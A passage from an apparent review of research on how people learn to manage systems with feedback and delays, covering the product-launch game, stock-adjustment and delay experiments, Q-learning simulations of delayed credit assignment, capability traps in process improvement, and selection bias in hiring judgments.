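Players can get better at this game in two ways. They can remember that demand reached about two million units a quarter last time and build for that, which Paich and Sterman call learning from surface features. This works as long as the next market resembles the last one. Or they can work out that fast growth uses up the supply of new customers, so a steep boom means an early and severe bust. This knowledge of the structure would also be useful for selling bicycles or medical scanners, where all the numbers are different.

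Both kinds of learning raise profits, so the average improvement can't show which one occurred. Paich and Sterman therefore compared how much players improved in easy and hard markets. Suppose a group starts at 60% of the benchmark in an easy market and −40% in a hard one. If they mainly learn the usual size of the market, both scores might rise by 30 points, leaving the gap at 100 points. If they learn how feedback produces the collapse, the gap should shrink, because they should improve most in the hard market, where ignoring feedback reduces profits most.

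In statistical terms, a shrinking gap is an interaction between practice and feedback strength. Paich and Sterman tested whether practice changed the effect of word of mouth, the effect of the replacement rate, or their combined effect, and found no significant interaction (p = 0.52, 0.74 and 0.42). If practice made no difference to these effects, chance alone would produce results at least this strong 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the test.

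The missing interaction matters because the conditions for learning were favourable. Players saw results immediately, nothing in the market was random, and they had a written description of how the market worked. They made nearly 200 pairs of decisions across fifty simulated years. If people can't learn a system's structure in this setting, a manager who sees two or three product launches in a career has much less chance of doing so.

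But the test was not very sensitive, because profits varied widely from run to run. On average, players scored about 85 percentage points lower in markets with few replacements than in those with many. A rough calculation from the variance Paich and Sterman report suggests that this gap could have halved between the first run and the fifth without the change being statistically significant. Their data rule out that practice closed the gap entirely, but not that a modest amount of structural learning took place.

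People also commonly get better at managing a system without understanding it better. Hsiao and Richardson's *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making* reviewed 33 experiments published between 1978 and 1997. Practice improved performance in nearly all of those that examined it, but the evidence was mixed on whether players could then say more about how the system worked, and in some experiments they could say less.

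### Building for the last market

The players' decisions give more direct evidence of what they learned. Paich and Sterman fitted a rule to each player's capacity targets in each run. It resembles the benchmark rule, except that it starts from a blend of current sales and a fixed expectation that the player brings to the run:

$$C^*_t = s\,D_e^{\,1-a_1}\,D_{t-1}^{\,a_1}\,(1+g_{t-1})^{a_2}\left(\frac{B_t}{C_t}\right)^{a_3}$$

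Here $s$ is the market share the player wants, and $D_e$ is the fixed expectation of demand. A player with $a_1 = 1$ follows current sales, while a player with $a_1 = 0$ ignores them and builds for the demand expected at the start. On average, the fitted rules explained 87% of the variation in players' targets.

| | Benchmark rule | Players, run 1 | Players, run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on current sales ($a_1$) | 1 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
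| Response to growth ($a_2$) | 2.88 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| Response to backlog ($a_3$) | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

With practice, players responded less to industry sales. If sales doubled, the typical player raised target capacity by about 40% in the first run and only 25% in the fifth, other things being equal. Players had learned roughly how big these markets get and built for that size, so the capacity they seem to have had in mind from the start rose from about 300,000 units a quarter to nearly 900,000.

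This is a form of anchoring, in which people start from a number they already have and adjust it too little. The small adjustment may have been partly deliberate. Paich and Sterman point out that a player who fears being left with empty factories might choose not to build enough capacity to meet peak demand. One player planned to do this in the final run by building early to the likely level of replacement sales. This player built capacity of about two million units and kept it there until quarter 30, while orders rose above five million.

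Players' response to growth hardly changed with practice. When industry sales grew by 20% in a quarter, the benchmark rule raised its target by 69% to allow for the growth still to come. The typical player lowered the target by about 1% in the first run and raised it by less than 2% in the fifth. Players responded slightly more to growth in markets with strong word of mouth, but still far too little. People often underestimate exponential growth even when they have nothing to manage, so misunderstanding the market may not be the only cause.

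Players' pricing didn't improve at all. During the boom, a player who couldn't fill all the orders could have charged more, earned more on each unit, and slowed the rush of new customers. But when the backlog was twice capacity, the typical player charged only about 1% more. Many matched the competitor's price cuts while their own customers waited months for delivery.

The fixed expectation is an indirect measurement, based on the part of a player's target that did not respond to anything in the current run, and it gave plausible values in only 410 of the 565 runs. But in many of the logs, players described the same strategy, and this strategy explains both main results. Remembering the size of earlier markets helps on average, because Paich and Sterman kept the number of potential customers the same in all five markets, but it doesn't help a player notice that the current market is growing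 twice as fast or prepare for the steeper fall that follows.

### Five runs, students and a tuned benchmark

The score of 492 to 73 makes the benchmark rule look better than it should, because the rule benefits from hindsight, as the one in the beer game did. Paich and Sterman chose its exponents, 2.88 and 0.83, by searching for the values that earned the most profit in the same five markets. A player who thought of the same rule before the first run would not have known how strongly to extrapolate. The comparisons between runs and between markets are more reliable, because they held up when Paich and Sterman used a different benchmark, in which capacity always matches demand exactly. That benchmark beat the players in 98% of runs, but it requires perfect foresight.

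It is unlikely that Paich and Sterman simply stopped too early by ending after five runs, though the evidence comes from a study with only nine. In Gary and Wood's *Mental Models, Decision Making and Performance in Complex Tasks*, 63 MBA students played a modified version six times in one session, and 43 of them played three more times fifteen weeks later. Most of the improvement came in the first three runs. In the harder version, which used the settings of Paich and Sterman's most difficult market, players never averaged more than 30% of a more demanding benchmark than Paich and Sterman's. They faced the same market every time, so even knowledge of its surface features should have raised their scores. Gary and Wood's *Unpacking Mental Models through Lab Experiments* reports that the players' decision rules stopped changing after the fourth run.

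When Gary and Wood tested players on which variables affected which, those with higher scores earned more, even fifteen weeks later. This doesn't prove that understanding the market caused the higher profits. In *Testing the Effects of a System Dynamics Decision Aid*, Gary and Wood gave some of 99 undergraduates a diagram of the market's causes and effects. Those students understood the market better, but the diagram had no significant direct effect on their profits. In another simulation, with 69 graduate students, similar diagrams raised average profit from $134 million to almost $250 million. So explaining a system's structure can improve results a great deal, but it doesn't reliably do so.

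Experienced professionals, like students, used short-sighted rules that led to boom and bust in an experiment by Bent Bakken and colleagues, which Gary, Dosi and Lovallo cite in *Boom and Bust Behavior*. The participants had many years in commercial property or oil tankers and managed simulations of their own industries. *Boom and Bust Behavior* also describes real cases such as EMI, which invented the CT scanner. EMI's medical electronics division made $29.1 million in 1977 and lost almost as much in 1978. Gary and colleagues argue that EMI could have estimated the size of the market fairly easily by counting hospitals. They may be right, but that is easier to say afterwards, and cases of companies that collapsed can't show how many others saw the peak coming.

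The best evidence that people can learn a system's structure comes from tasks that look different but work alike. Bakken built a game about oil tankers and a game about property on the same underlying model. The Systems Thinker reported his preliminary finding that people who had played the property game first earned more in the tanker game than those who had not. Some of that gain could have come from general practice at business games. In one experiment in *Enhancing mental models, analogical transfer, and performance in strategic decision making* (Gary, Wood and Pillinger, 2012), 96 students managed a production team and then a cricket team governed by the same relationships. Those who had practised on varied versions of the first task did better on the second, but only about half of them noticed that the two tasks were alike.

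## Experiments that vary delay, feedback strength and noise separately

The beer game and the simulated product launch each combine several difficulties, including delays, action feedback and changing demand. Hsiao and Richardson's review found that task complexity usually had a significant effect on performance, but complexity can mean any of these difficulties. Other researchers have therefore varied one feature at a time. Their results disagree about which feature is worst, probably because how much a delay hurts performance depends on where it occurs in the task and whether the player knows how long it is.

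### Production that changes sales

In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) asked 13 MIT students to hold an inventory at a target level for 30 periods by raising or lowering production. The task penalized them for missing the target and, more steeply, for changing production. Both penalties grew with the square of the miss or change, so a large one was penalized more than several small ones with the same total.

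One part of sales rose or fell at random by up to 20 units each period. The other part, the action feedback, depended on the student's own production, and Diehl varied its strength and delay. In the strongest positive version, each extra unit of production added 0.6 units to sales, and in the strongest negative version it took 0.6 units away. Depending on the version, production affected sales immediately, after two periods or after four. Students played 13 versions in different orders, including one with no action feedback, and Diehl told them the strength and delay each time.

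The link changes how much a student has to adjust production. Suppose the inventory is 10 units short, the effect on sales is immediate, and the student wants to close the gap in one period. Without a link, 10 extra units of production are enough. With a link of +0.6, sales rise by 6 units for every 10 extra units produced, so the student needs to make 25 extra. With a link of −0.6, sales fall as production rises, and 6.25 extra units are enough. A student who adds 10 units in every case will fall short with the positive link and overshoot with the negative one.

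The table gives average scores after Diehl removed the effect of practice. A score is the lowest possible cost divided by the student's cost, so 1 would be perfect.

| Delay before sales respond | Link −0.6 | Link −0.3 | No link | Link +0.3 | Link +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.703 | 0.640 | 0.435 |
| Two periods | 0.450 | 0.666 | – | 0.566 | 0.529 |
| Four periods | 0.438 | 0.546 | – | 0.662 | 0.493 |

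Students did best with no link, scoring 0.70 on average. They averaged about 0.6 with the weaker links and 0.48 with the stronger ones, whichever direction the link ran. The harm from stronger feedback was statistically significant at the 5% level when the feedback was negative, but only at the 10% level when it was positive. Delay made almost no difference. Without the no-link version, the average score was 0.55 with no delay, 0.55 with a delay of two periods and 0.53 with a delay of four.

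This is weak evidence that delays are harmless. Only nine students finished all 13 games, and they differed a lot from one another, so a moderate effect of delay could easily have gone unnoticed. The delay was also unusually gentle. Production reached the inventory immediately; only its side effect on sales was delayed, and students knew by how many periods.

Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, studied delay and feedback strength again. Özgün and Barlas (2012), in *Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity*, cite that article as evidence that delay worsens performance and that feedback strength matters. But they also list Diehl's 1989 report among the studies in which delay worsened performance, and Diehl found no such effect, so their list is only a rough guide.

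### Delays of unknown length

Özgün and Barlas ran an experiment with 24 engineering students, who each managed a textile company's T-shirt production for 40 simulated days. The stock started at 150 or 250 shirts, and the student had to bring it to 200 quickly and keep it there. In the basic game, production changed as soon as the student moved a slider, and the only difficulty was working out how many shirts customers were buying, which varied a little from day to day.

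After the basic game and one hard game, the students split into three groups of eight. One group played eight games in which production responded between two and eleven days late. Another played games with a nonlinear response, in which the slider did almost nothing over part of its range and then had an abrupt effect. The last group's games had a reinforcing loop, in which a larger stock led to higher sales, which automatically led to more production. Everyone finished by playing the basic game again.

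The score was the stock's total distance from the target over the 40 days, minus the smallest total possible. A long delay forces the stock off target for some days whatever the player does, and without this subtraction, those days would have counted as mistakes.

Only delay made students' scores worse. They scored far worse in the delayed games than in their final basic game (p = 0.00002), and somewhat worse than in their first basic game, when they had hardly practised (p = 0.08). Their scores in the nonlinear games and the games with the reinforcing loop were no worse than in the basic game, even in the most extreme versions. Özgün and Barlas had reached a similar result in 2011 with a game about managing growth. In *Analysis of the Effects of Different Complexity Factors*, again only delay made scores significantly worse.

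In the delayed games, a typical player overshot like the bather in the shower. The player saw the stock rising, cut production to the minimum and kept it there when the cut had no immediate effect, so the stock later fell well below the target. The swings lasted longer when the delay was longer.

The players knew that there was a delay, and the strategies they wrote down afterwards were mostly sensible. One described trying extreme settings first and then moving gradually towards an estimated balance. But they didn't know how long the delay was, and random sales made it hard to work out. Atkins, Wood and Rutgers found something similar in *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), which compared two ways of presenting results to players. In both groups, the reasons people gave for their decisions showed that they knew about the complicating features but could not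 cope with them.

Diehl found that feedback hurt performance and delay didn't, while Özgün and Barlas found the reverse, but their tasks differed. In the T-shirt game, there was a delay of unknown length between players' decisions and the stock. Its reinforcing loop weakened as the stock approached 200, and because nothing else slowed the players down, most of them got there quickly and were then barely affected by the loop. The weaker versions of the loop also came with a balancing loop that helped players. Diehl's feedback link kept its full strength for the whole game. Neither experiment therefore shows whether delay or feedback is harder to handle in general, and a task that combined an unknown delay with feedback that stayed strong would presumably be harder than either task. *Effects of systemic complexity factors on task difficulty* (2015), the journal version of the T-shirt study,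 adds tests of the factors in combination, and again only delay worsened performance relative to the basic game.

The length of the delay mattered less than one might expect. Some versions spread the response over many days, so that a little of it showed almost immediately, while others delivered all of it after a fixed wait. Longer delays did more harm when the response came all at once or nearly so. Seeing a little of the response early may help the player anticipate the rest, but the evidence is thin because there were only eight players and eight delay lengths.

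All three groups got better at the games they practised. When they returned to the basic game at the end, only the nonlinear and feedback groups did significantly better than they had at the start. After the 2011 growth game, some players who had practised with delays did worse in the basic version than before. Özgün and Barlas think the delayed games were less like the basic one. Players may also have picked up habits, such as pushing hard and then waiting, that don't help when the stock responds immediately. The delay group had only eight people, so its lack of a significant improvement does not prove that they learned nothing.

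### A strategy that pays later

In a stock-management task, everyone agrees on the goal, and delay makes it harder to reach. Delay can also affect which goal people pursue. In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (2020, in print 2023), Rahmandad and Gary put people in charge of a simulated service firm, such as a retail chain or an airline, and observed which strategy they settled on.

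Such a firm can make money in two ways. It can take what researchers call the low road, keeping labour costs down with simple standardised jobs, last-minute schedules and quick, cheap recruitment. Or it can take the high road, paying more, training people and giving them more varied work in teams. Either can work, but mixtures tend to do worse. For example, a firm that raises wages without changing the jobs pays for capable staff but doesn't use their abilities. A manager who moves gradually from the low road to the high road will therefore see profits fall before they rise.

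An invented example shows how delay affects this choice. Suppose the low road earns 100 a quarter from the start, and the high road earns 60 a quarter while staff are learning and 150 after that. A manager tries the high road for eight quarters. If the learning takes two quarters, the trial earns 1,020, compared with 800 on the low road, and the manager stays. If the learning takes ten quarters, the trial earns only 480, and the manager goes back to the low road two quarters before the high road would have started to earn more.

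Rahmandad and Gary's 2018 conference version, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, describes an experiment with 249 people. The researchers recruited 859 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept only those who passed a strict test of attention and understanding and then finished the task attentively. Each person set pay and the structure of work for 24 simulated quarters, and did this four times. They then named the strategy they thought would earn the most in the long run, and were paid according to how good it was. The high road was 50% more profitable. Delays were either short or long, and results either followed exactly from the decisions or had random variation added, which made four conditions.

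Long delays pushed people's final choices, on average, towards the low road in both pay and work structure, and lowered the profits those choices would have earned. This happened even though only the final choice counted, so people could use the four rounds purely to experiment. But delay, noise and background characteristics such as age and education together accounted for only 3% to 7% of the variation between participants, depending on the measure.

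Noise did less harm than delay, and mainly when delays were short. It reduced the performance of people's final strategies by about 1,600 points on the study's scale with short delays and by about 230 with long ones. That difference was significant only at the 10% level, so it is the least secure of the findings. If it is real, a likely reason is that long delays had already led most people to the low road, so noise could do little further harm. The smaller effect with long delays doesn't show that noise is unimportant whenever results take a long time to arrive.

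### Eighty-one histories

A chess player who loses on move 40 may have made the decisive mistake on move 12. Working out which earlier actions deserve the credit or blame for a result is called the credit assignment problem. *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems* traces the idea to a 1961 paper by AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* (Rahmandad, 2008) uses simulated organisations to work out how fast the problem grows with delay.

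Each organisation in the simulation chooses one of three actions every period, and its payoff depends on that action and on those of the last $K$ periods. The same action can therefore pay well after one history and nothing after another. A learner who wants to know what an action is worth has to treat each history as a separate situation, and the number of histories is

$$3^K$$

With a delay of one period, there are three possible histories. With a delay of four periods, there are $3^4 = 81$, and the organisation has to estimate a value for each of three actions in each one, or 243 values in total. With a delay of six periods, there are 729 histories.

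The organisations learn by a standard method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q$ of the long-run value of each action after each history. Suppose that after some history the three estimates are 0.3, 0.7 and 2. In the simplest setting, the organisation chooses among the actions with probabilities in proportion to these values, so 10%, 23% and 67%. It then updates the estimate for the action it took:

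$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{next}})$$

Here $r$ is the payoff, $Q_{\text{next}}$ is the highest estimate available from the new situation, and $\gamma$ discounts future payoffs. The learning rate $\alpha$ is the weight on the new information. If the old estimate is 2, $r$ is 1, $Q_{\text{next}}$ is 3, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 1, the estimate rises to 2.5.

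The table shows the results when Rahmandad tuned the learning settings separately for each delay to give the organisations the best chance. The time to settle is the number of periods before their average performance stopped improving.

| Delay (periods) | Histories | Time to settle | On the best strategy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 64 | 76% |
| 2 | 9 | 97 | 30% |
| 3 | 27 | 252 | 5.5% |
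| 4 | 81 | 870 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 243 | 2,690 | 2.3% |
| 6 | 729 | 9,065 | 1.3% |

Each extra period of delay multiplied the learning time by about 2.8, close to the factor of 3 expected from the number of histories. If a period is a quarter of a year, organisations with a four-quarter delay took more than two centuries to settle, and hardly any settled on the best strategy.

Delay can also hinder learning by making the best strategy look bad at first. In Rahmandad's basic task with a four-period delay, the best strategy is to invest (action 0) for four periods and then harvest (action 2), which yields 1 every fifth period. An organisation that tries investing gets nothing for four periods, so its estimate of investing stays low and it may give up before the harvest. Taking the middling action 1 every period yields only about 0.03, but it does so from early on. Rahmandad examined ten organisations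 picked at random and found that all had fallen into repeating cycles of actions. One had found the best strategy, and another kept taking the middling action. In a larger sample, organisations had tried 78% of the possible combinations of history and action fewer than ten times in 40,000 periods.

Simulated organisations largely overcame the delay when they waited longer before favouring any action. When they spent the first 60% of their time choosing evenly among the actions they had already tried, 96% found the best strategy with a four-period delay and 84% with a six-period delay. But these runs lasted 4,000 and 24,000 periods respectively, which is 1,000 and 6,000 years if each period is a quarter.

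The exponential growth depends on treating every history as different, which people don't do. Onno Eberhard, a doctoral student at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes an alternative for software in AIhub's *Memory traces in reinforcement learning* (2025). A simulated agent sees a coloured signal at the start of a corridor and must remember it at the far end, where the corridor splits. If the agent stores every recent observation separately, the amount of data it needs to learn grows exponentially with the corridor's length. It can instead keep a single fading average, $z_t = \lambda z_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,y_t$, where $y_t$ is the latest observation and $\lambda$ sets how slowly old ones fade. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the first signal still has about 35% of its original strength after ten steps. The data needed then grows only as a power of the corridor's length, which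 is far slower.

The supply line, the total ordered but not yet delivered, is a similar shortcut. If a shopkeeper can order 0, 1 or 2 cases a week and has four weeks of orders on the way, there are 81 possible sequences of orders but only nine possible totals, from 0 to 8 cases. A good mental model can make a long delay manageable by showing which few facts about the past matter. But the beer game players' neglect of the supply line suggests that people often don't find such shortcuts for themselves.

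Rahmandad also gave the simulated organisations the number of periods to look back, an advantage that real learners often lack. A learner who misjudges the delay faces a different problem, which the next section describes.

### Managers who trust their experience

Rahmandad and Gary also gave their service firm task to experienced managers. Long delays led the managers to favour quick returns, as they did the general participants. When the task worked differently from how the managers expected, they did worse than the general participants because they were more confident in their prior beliefs and gave them up less easily.

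A simple calculation shows how confidence can do this. Suppose two people both start out believing that strategy A earns 20 more a quarter than strategy B, when in fact B earns 50 more. Each new result shows the true difference, and each person averages it with their initial belief:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{20m - 50n}{m + n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of results seen so far, and $m$ is the number of results that the initial belief is worth. After five results, a novice with $m = 2$ has an estimate of −30 and switches to B, while a manager with $m = 20$ has an estimate of +6 and stays with A. The manager switches only after nine results. If results arrive weekly, this takes about two months, and the manager's confidence does little harm. But if each result takes a year and they come one at a time, the manager stays with the wrong strategy for nine years. Noise makes this worse, because a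 result that might be luck deserves less weight.

A manager who has watched real firms for twenty years can rationally trust that experience over a few results, and that confidence would have helped if the simulated firm had worked like the real ones. The experiment shows what happens when experience comes from a system that works differently, but not how often this happens in a manager's own industry. Like the results of the ranch managers who played the beer game, it suggests that experience with slow systems is no general protection against mistakes. A later section covers whether the prior beliefs of AI experts work the same way.

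In one set of Rahmandad's simulations with a four-period delay, the rule that determined the payoffs changed at random halfway through. The simulated organisations kept their old estimates and, after another 2,000 periods of learning, performed worse than they had before the change. Making them as willing to experiment after the change as new organisations did not help, because the old estimates soon led them back to the old cycles. Organisations that started with beliefs that were half right took 1,712 periods to settle, only slightly fewer than the 1,830 for those that started with random beliefs, while those that started with correct beliefs took 343.

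In the simulations in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, delays made organisations' performance more varied, because each locked into whatever cycle happened to work early. Among Rahmandad and Gary's human players, by contrast, delays tended to make strategies more alike. The simulated organisations had no common background, whereas people share ideas about how a business works and can all see which strategy succeeds first. So when results are slow, experienced people may agree on a strategy because they started from the same beliefs, and their agreement is poor evidence that any of them learned it from results.

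## Learning the wrong lesson from one's own actions

A factory manager who is short of output can press the staff to work harder, and output will usually rise at once. If the extra hours come out of maintenance, output will fall later, when the machines start to break down. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) argues that managers in this position tend to conclude that the pressure worked and that the staff had been lazy. The results they see then strengthen this belief, even when it is false.

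Their evidence comes from an American carmaker's division that designed and made electronic components. Repenning interviewed 56 people there, from machine operators to the division's general manager. Before a reform in the late 1980s, the division judged line supervisors every day on how many units they produced per worker, and vice-presidents sometimes tracked a single machine's performance. One employee recalled that a team leader whose line was producing 20% scrap would refuse to stop and fix the fault, because stopping meant missing the day's target.

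### How pressure seems to work

Repenning and Sterman distinguish defects from the process problems that cause them. A defect is a bad part, which anyone can see. A process problem, such as a dull cutting tool, keeps producing bad parts until someone fixes it. Process problems are a stock that grows as machines wear and shrinks when people do maintenance.

Suppose a crew has 100 hours a week and makes 10 parts an hour. Each process problem spoils 1% of the parts. Two new problems appear every week, and fixing one takes 10 hours. If the crew spends 80 hours on production and 20 on maintenance, the number of problems stays at 20 and the crew makes 640 good parts a week. Then the manager demands more, and the crew quietly stops doing maintenance and spends all 100 hours on production. Output rises at first, but problems accumulate, and by week 9 the crew is back to 640 good parts a week, so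 the manager adds 10 hours of overtime.

| Week | Production hours | Maintenance hours | Process problems | Good parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 20 | 20 | 640 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 800 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 28 | 720 |
| 9 | 100 | 0 | 36 | 640 |
| 10 | 110 | 0 | 38 | 682 |
| 12 | 110 | 0 | 42 | 638 |
| 14 | 110 | 0 | 46 | 594 |

When the pressure starts in week 1, the crew works the same 100 hours as before, and output jumps by a quarter only because they skip maintenance. The skipped maintenance then makes output fade over two months, and it jumps again with the overtime. From the output, it looks to the manager as if the crew works when someone pushes them and slacks off afterwards.

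A manager may understandably blame the staff, because their effort comes just before the output and in the same place, while a worn tool may have been spoiling parts for weeks. People also tend to attribute others' behavior to their character and overlook their circumstances, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. Repenning and Sterman acknowledge a debate over how fundamental it is and whether it is always an error, but they point out that overworked managers are more prone to it because they have little time to consider other explanations and seldom expect to do the workers' jobs themselves.

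The staff can add to the confusion by hiding their shortcuts, since few people like telling the boss they can't meet every target. One project manager told Repenning that when his part of a project fell behind, his boss made him phone in a progress report every hour. The team was already working around the clock, and the calls took up time they needed. They soon solved the problem, which presumably convinced the boss that the calls had helped.

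Over time the false belief can become true. Once the crew has no maintenance left to cut, more pressure achieves little, so managers add closer monitoring, and the staff find ways around it. At the carmaker, supervisors built up secret stocks of unfinished parts so that their lines could run 800 units on days when the schedule called for 700. Engineers claimed to be on schedule at weekly reviews that people called the "liar's club". One executive responded by telling every team that it was late. A manager who discovers such evasion has real evidence that the staff can't be trusted, but the manager's own policies caused the evasion.

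Going back to maintenance lowers output at first. If the crew in the example dropped the overtime in week 12 and spent 40 hours a week on maintenance, it would make 348 good parts that week instead of 638. Output would stay below 480 for 11 weeks, until the number of problems was back to 20. A manager who reviewed the new policy after a month would probably cancel it. Even when maintenance succeeds, its results may be hard to see. One manager at the carmaker said, "nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened."

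Cutting maintenance can also look safe for a long time. If a crew fixes four problems a week while two new ones appear, it can cut maintenance by a quarter and the number of problems will still fall by one a week. The manager immediately gets more output while the process keeps improving, so another cut looks sensible.

Repenning and Sterman inferred this loop from interviews, company records and earlier research rather than measuring it directly. Most of the interviews took place after the events, when people knew the outcome. The direct evidence of managers blaming their staff comes mainly from product development. Factory managers said little about what they had believed before the reform, although several later credited its success to having stopped blaming people.

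### One boss, two programmes

The same general manager led two improvement programmes, and only one succeeded. The first aimed to shorten production time. He had found that one product spent 18 days in the factory, and that useful work was done on it for just 0.5% of that time. In the first year, the pilot plant cut its production time by more than half. Between 1988 and 1995, the division's average fell from about 15 days to less than one. This freed so much floor space that the company dropped two of five planned new plants, saving hundreds of millions of dollars.

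The second programme introduced a new process for developing products. Engineers were supposed to document their designs for others to reuse, in addition to doing their normal work, but the company punished missed launch dates more than anything else. None of the engineers Repenning interviewed thought the programme had materially changed their job. Its leaders blamed a lack of discipline. One of them, without mentioning the deadlines, said that Japanese and German people were more disciplined by culture.

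Repenning and Sterman attribute the different outcomes to delay. Making a product never took more than a month, so the factories saw results within a few months, before much else had changed. The early gains also freed time for further improvements. Development projects took more than three years. By the time one finished, the company had changed its staff, structure and technology. Without quick results, people judged the programme by personal experience and rumour.

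This is plausible, but comparing two programmes can't separate the effect of delay from that of their other differences. Engineers on the pilot projects at first lacked computers powerful enough to run the new design software, and the library of reusable designs was almost empty. Either problem might have caused the programme to fail even if results had come quickly. The researchers also chose these two programmes because their outcomes were so different.

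### A learner with the wrong delay

*Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, 2009) uses a simulation to isolate the effect of delay. A simulated manager divides effort among activities and learns from the results. The manager acts on a belief about how long each delay is, which may be wrong.

In the 2002 conference version, *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, the manager has 100 units of effort to divide among three activities, and the payoff is

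$$P = E_1^{1/2}\,E_2^{1/3}\,E_3^{1/6}$$

Here $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$ are the amounts of effort now taking effect. The best fixed division is 50, 33.3 and 16.7, which yields a payoff of 36.4. Dividing the effort equally yields 33.3, or 92% of that. Without delays, the problem is easy because the payoff has a single smooth peak, which a manager can reach by repeatedly taking small steps that raise the payoff.

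The simulated manager learns by one of four procedures:

- **Reinforcement** gives more weight to the activities that received the most effort when payoffs were high, and gradually forgets old results.
- **Local search** tries random variations on the current division and moves towards any that beats the recent average.
- **Correlation** tracks whether the payoff rises or falls with each activity, then does more of the activities that go with higher payoffs.
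- **Regression** is the most rational. It knows the exact form of the equation and uses all past results to estimate the three exponents, from which it calculates the best division.

The table shows the average payoff after 240 periods as a share of the best lasting payoff. For the second column of results, Rahmandad and colleagues randomly drew the true delay for the first activity and the manager's belief about it, each between 0 and 16 periods, and varied other settings too. The last column gives the estimated loss for each period of error in the manager's belief.

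| Procedure | No delay | Random delays and beliefs | Loss per period of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | 93.8% | 76.6% | 0.7 |
| Local search | 97.4% | 62.8% | 1.2 |
| Correlation | 99.8% | 76.5% | 1.8 |
| Regression | 99.7% | 84.5% | 2.6 |

Regression still did best on average, but it lost the most for each period of error. In another test, the manager always believed there was no delay and learned from twenty years of experience, if each period is a month. As the true delay grew, all four procedures eventually did worse than the 74.5% a manager would average by picking a division at random and never changing it.

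Suppose the manager starts at the best division and moves 10 units from the first activity to the second. Effort on the first activity takes effect after a delay, so its old 50 units still count while the second activity already benefits from the extra 10. The payoff rises from 36.4 to 39.7, which is more than any fixed division can earn. Once the delay has passed, the payoff falls to 35.5. A manager who believes that effort acts at once will credit the rise to the move and blame the later fall on something more recent.

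Knowing the equation doesn't prevent this mistake. The regression procedure matches each payoff with the wrong period's effort on the first activity. Moving effort away from that activity tends to raise the payoff at first, so the procedure can easily underestimate the activity's exponent. If its estimates were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, it would divide the effort into 10, 60 and 30, and the payoff would be 21.8, or 60% of the best possible.

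The manager may then stop looking for anything better. In all four procedures, the manager experiments less when recent experiments have brought no improvement. Once the division of effort stops changing, the delay no longer causes surprises, because the effort from several periods ago is the same as the effort now. The payoff is steady, small experiments don't improve it, and the manager can't know that a payoff of 36.4 was possible. About 95% of the regression runs with random delays settled this way, including many in which the manager's belief about the delay was badly wrong.

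Rahmandad and colleagues give the example of a plant manager who expects an improvement programme to pay off in three months when it takes a year. After three months, output is still down because of the hours spent on the programme, so he decides it has failed and moves people back to production. Output rises, and he cuts the time spent on improvement a little more. Eventually the damage from earlier cuts cancels out the gain from each new one, and any change seems to make things worse. He concludes that he has found the best balance between production and improvement.

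The model doesn't let the manager test a false belief about the delay. In the 2009 version, all four procedures reliably found the best division when the manager judged the delays correctly, so the result depends on the manager continuing to misjudge them. One could object that such a learner is bound to go wrong, and that a sensible manager would test the belief. Rahmandad and colleagues reply that delays are hard to estimate. Economists, for example, took decades to agree on how long capital investment takes.

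Experiments also suggest that false beliefs can survive a lot of feedback. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2020) gave people a task in which most of them started out neglecting the base rate (how common something is in general). They learned slowly, and after 200 rounds of feedback they had only partly corrected the mistake. The task did not involve delays, so it supports the general point about mental models more than the particular claim about misjudged delays.

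### The applicants nobody sees

In the factory, the manager eventually sees the damage but misreads it. In other cases, a person's decision determines which results anyone will ever see. In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people are so confident in their judgment when studies had repeatedly found it to be poor. Part of their answer was that someone who acts on a judgment often sees only what happens to the people or projects they chose.

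Suppose a firm has 1,000 applicants for 200 places on a training scheme, and half of the applicants would succeed without help. The selector interviews everyone and is confident about her choices, but she has no skill, so half of the people she accepts would also succeed without help. The firm then gives everyone on the scheme a mentor and extra training, which enables 60% of those who would otherwise have failed to succeed.

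| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 200 | 800 |
| Would succeed without help | 100 | 400 |
| Would succeed with help | 160 | 640 |
| Successes the selector sees | 160 | none |

The selector sees 160 successes out of 200, a hit rate of 80%. She would have had the same rate if she had drawn names from a hat. In general, if a share $p$ of the people she accepts would succeed without help, and the help rescues a share $t$ of the rest, her hit rate is

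$$h = p + (1 - p)\,t$$

Here the hit rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Her skill is the difference between $p$ and the share of all applicants who would succeed without help, and she can't work that out from $h$ alone. A skilled selector, 70% of whose picks would succeed without help, would have a hit rate of 88%. In a firm that takes on only 20 people a year, chance typically moves the rate by about nine percentage points, so one year's results could easily make the selector with no skill look better.

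Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model of this situation and found that overconfidence in poor judgment could arise and persist under a wide range of conditions. Besides the help given to those accepted, the model included the base rate of success and the selection ratio (the share of applicants accepted). If most applicants would succeed anyway, almost any selector looks good. A selector with a little skill also looks better when there are fewer places, because she accepts only the applicants she is surest about.

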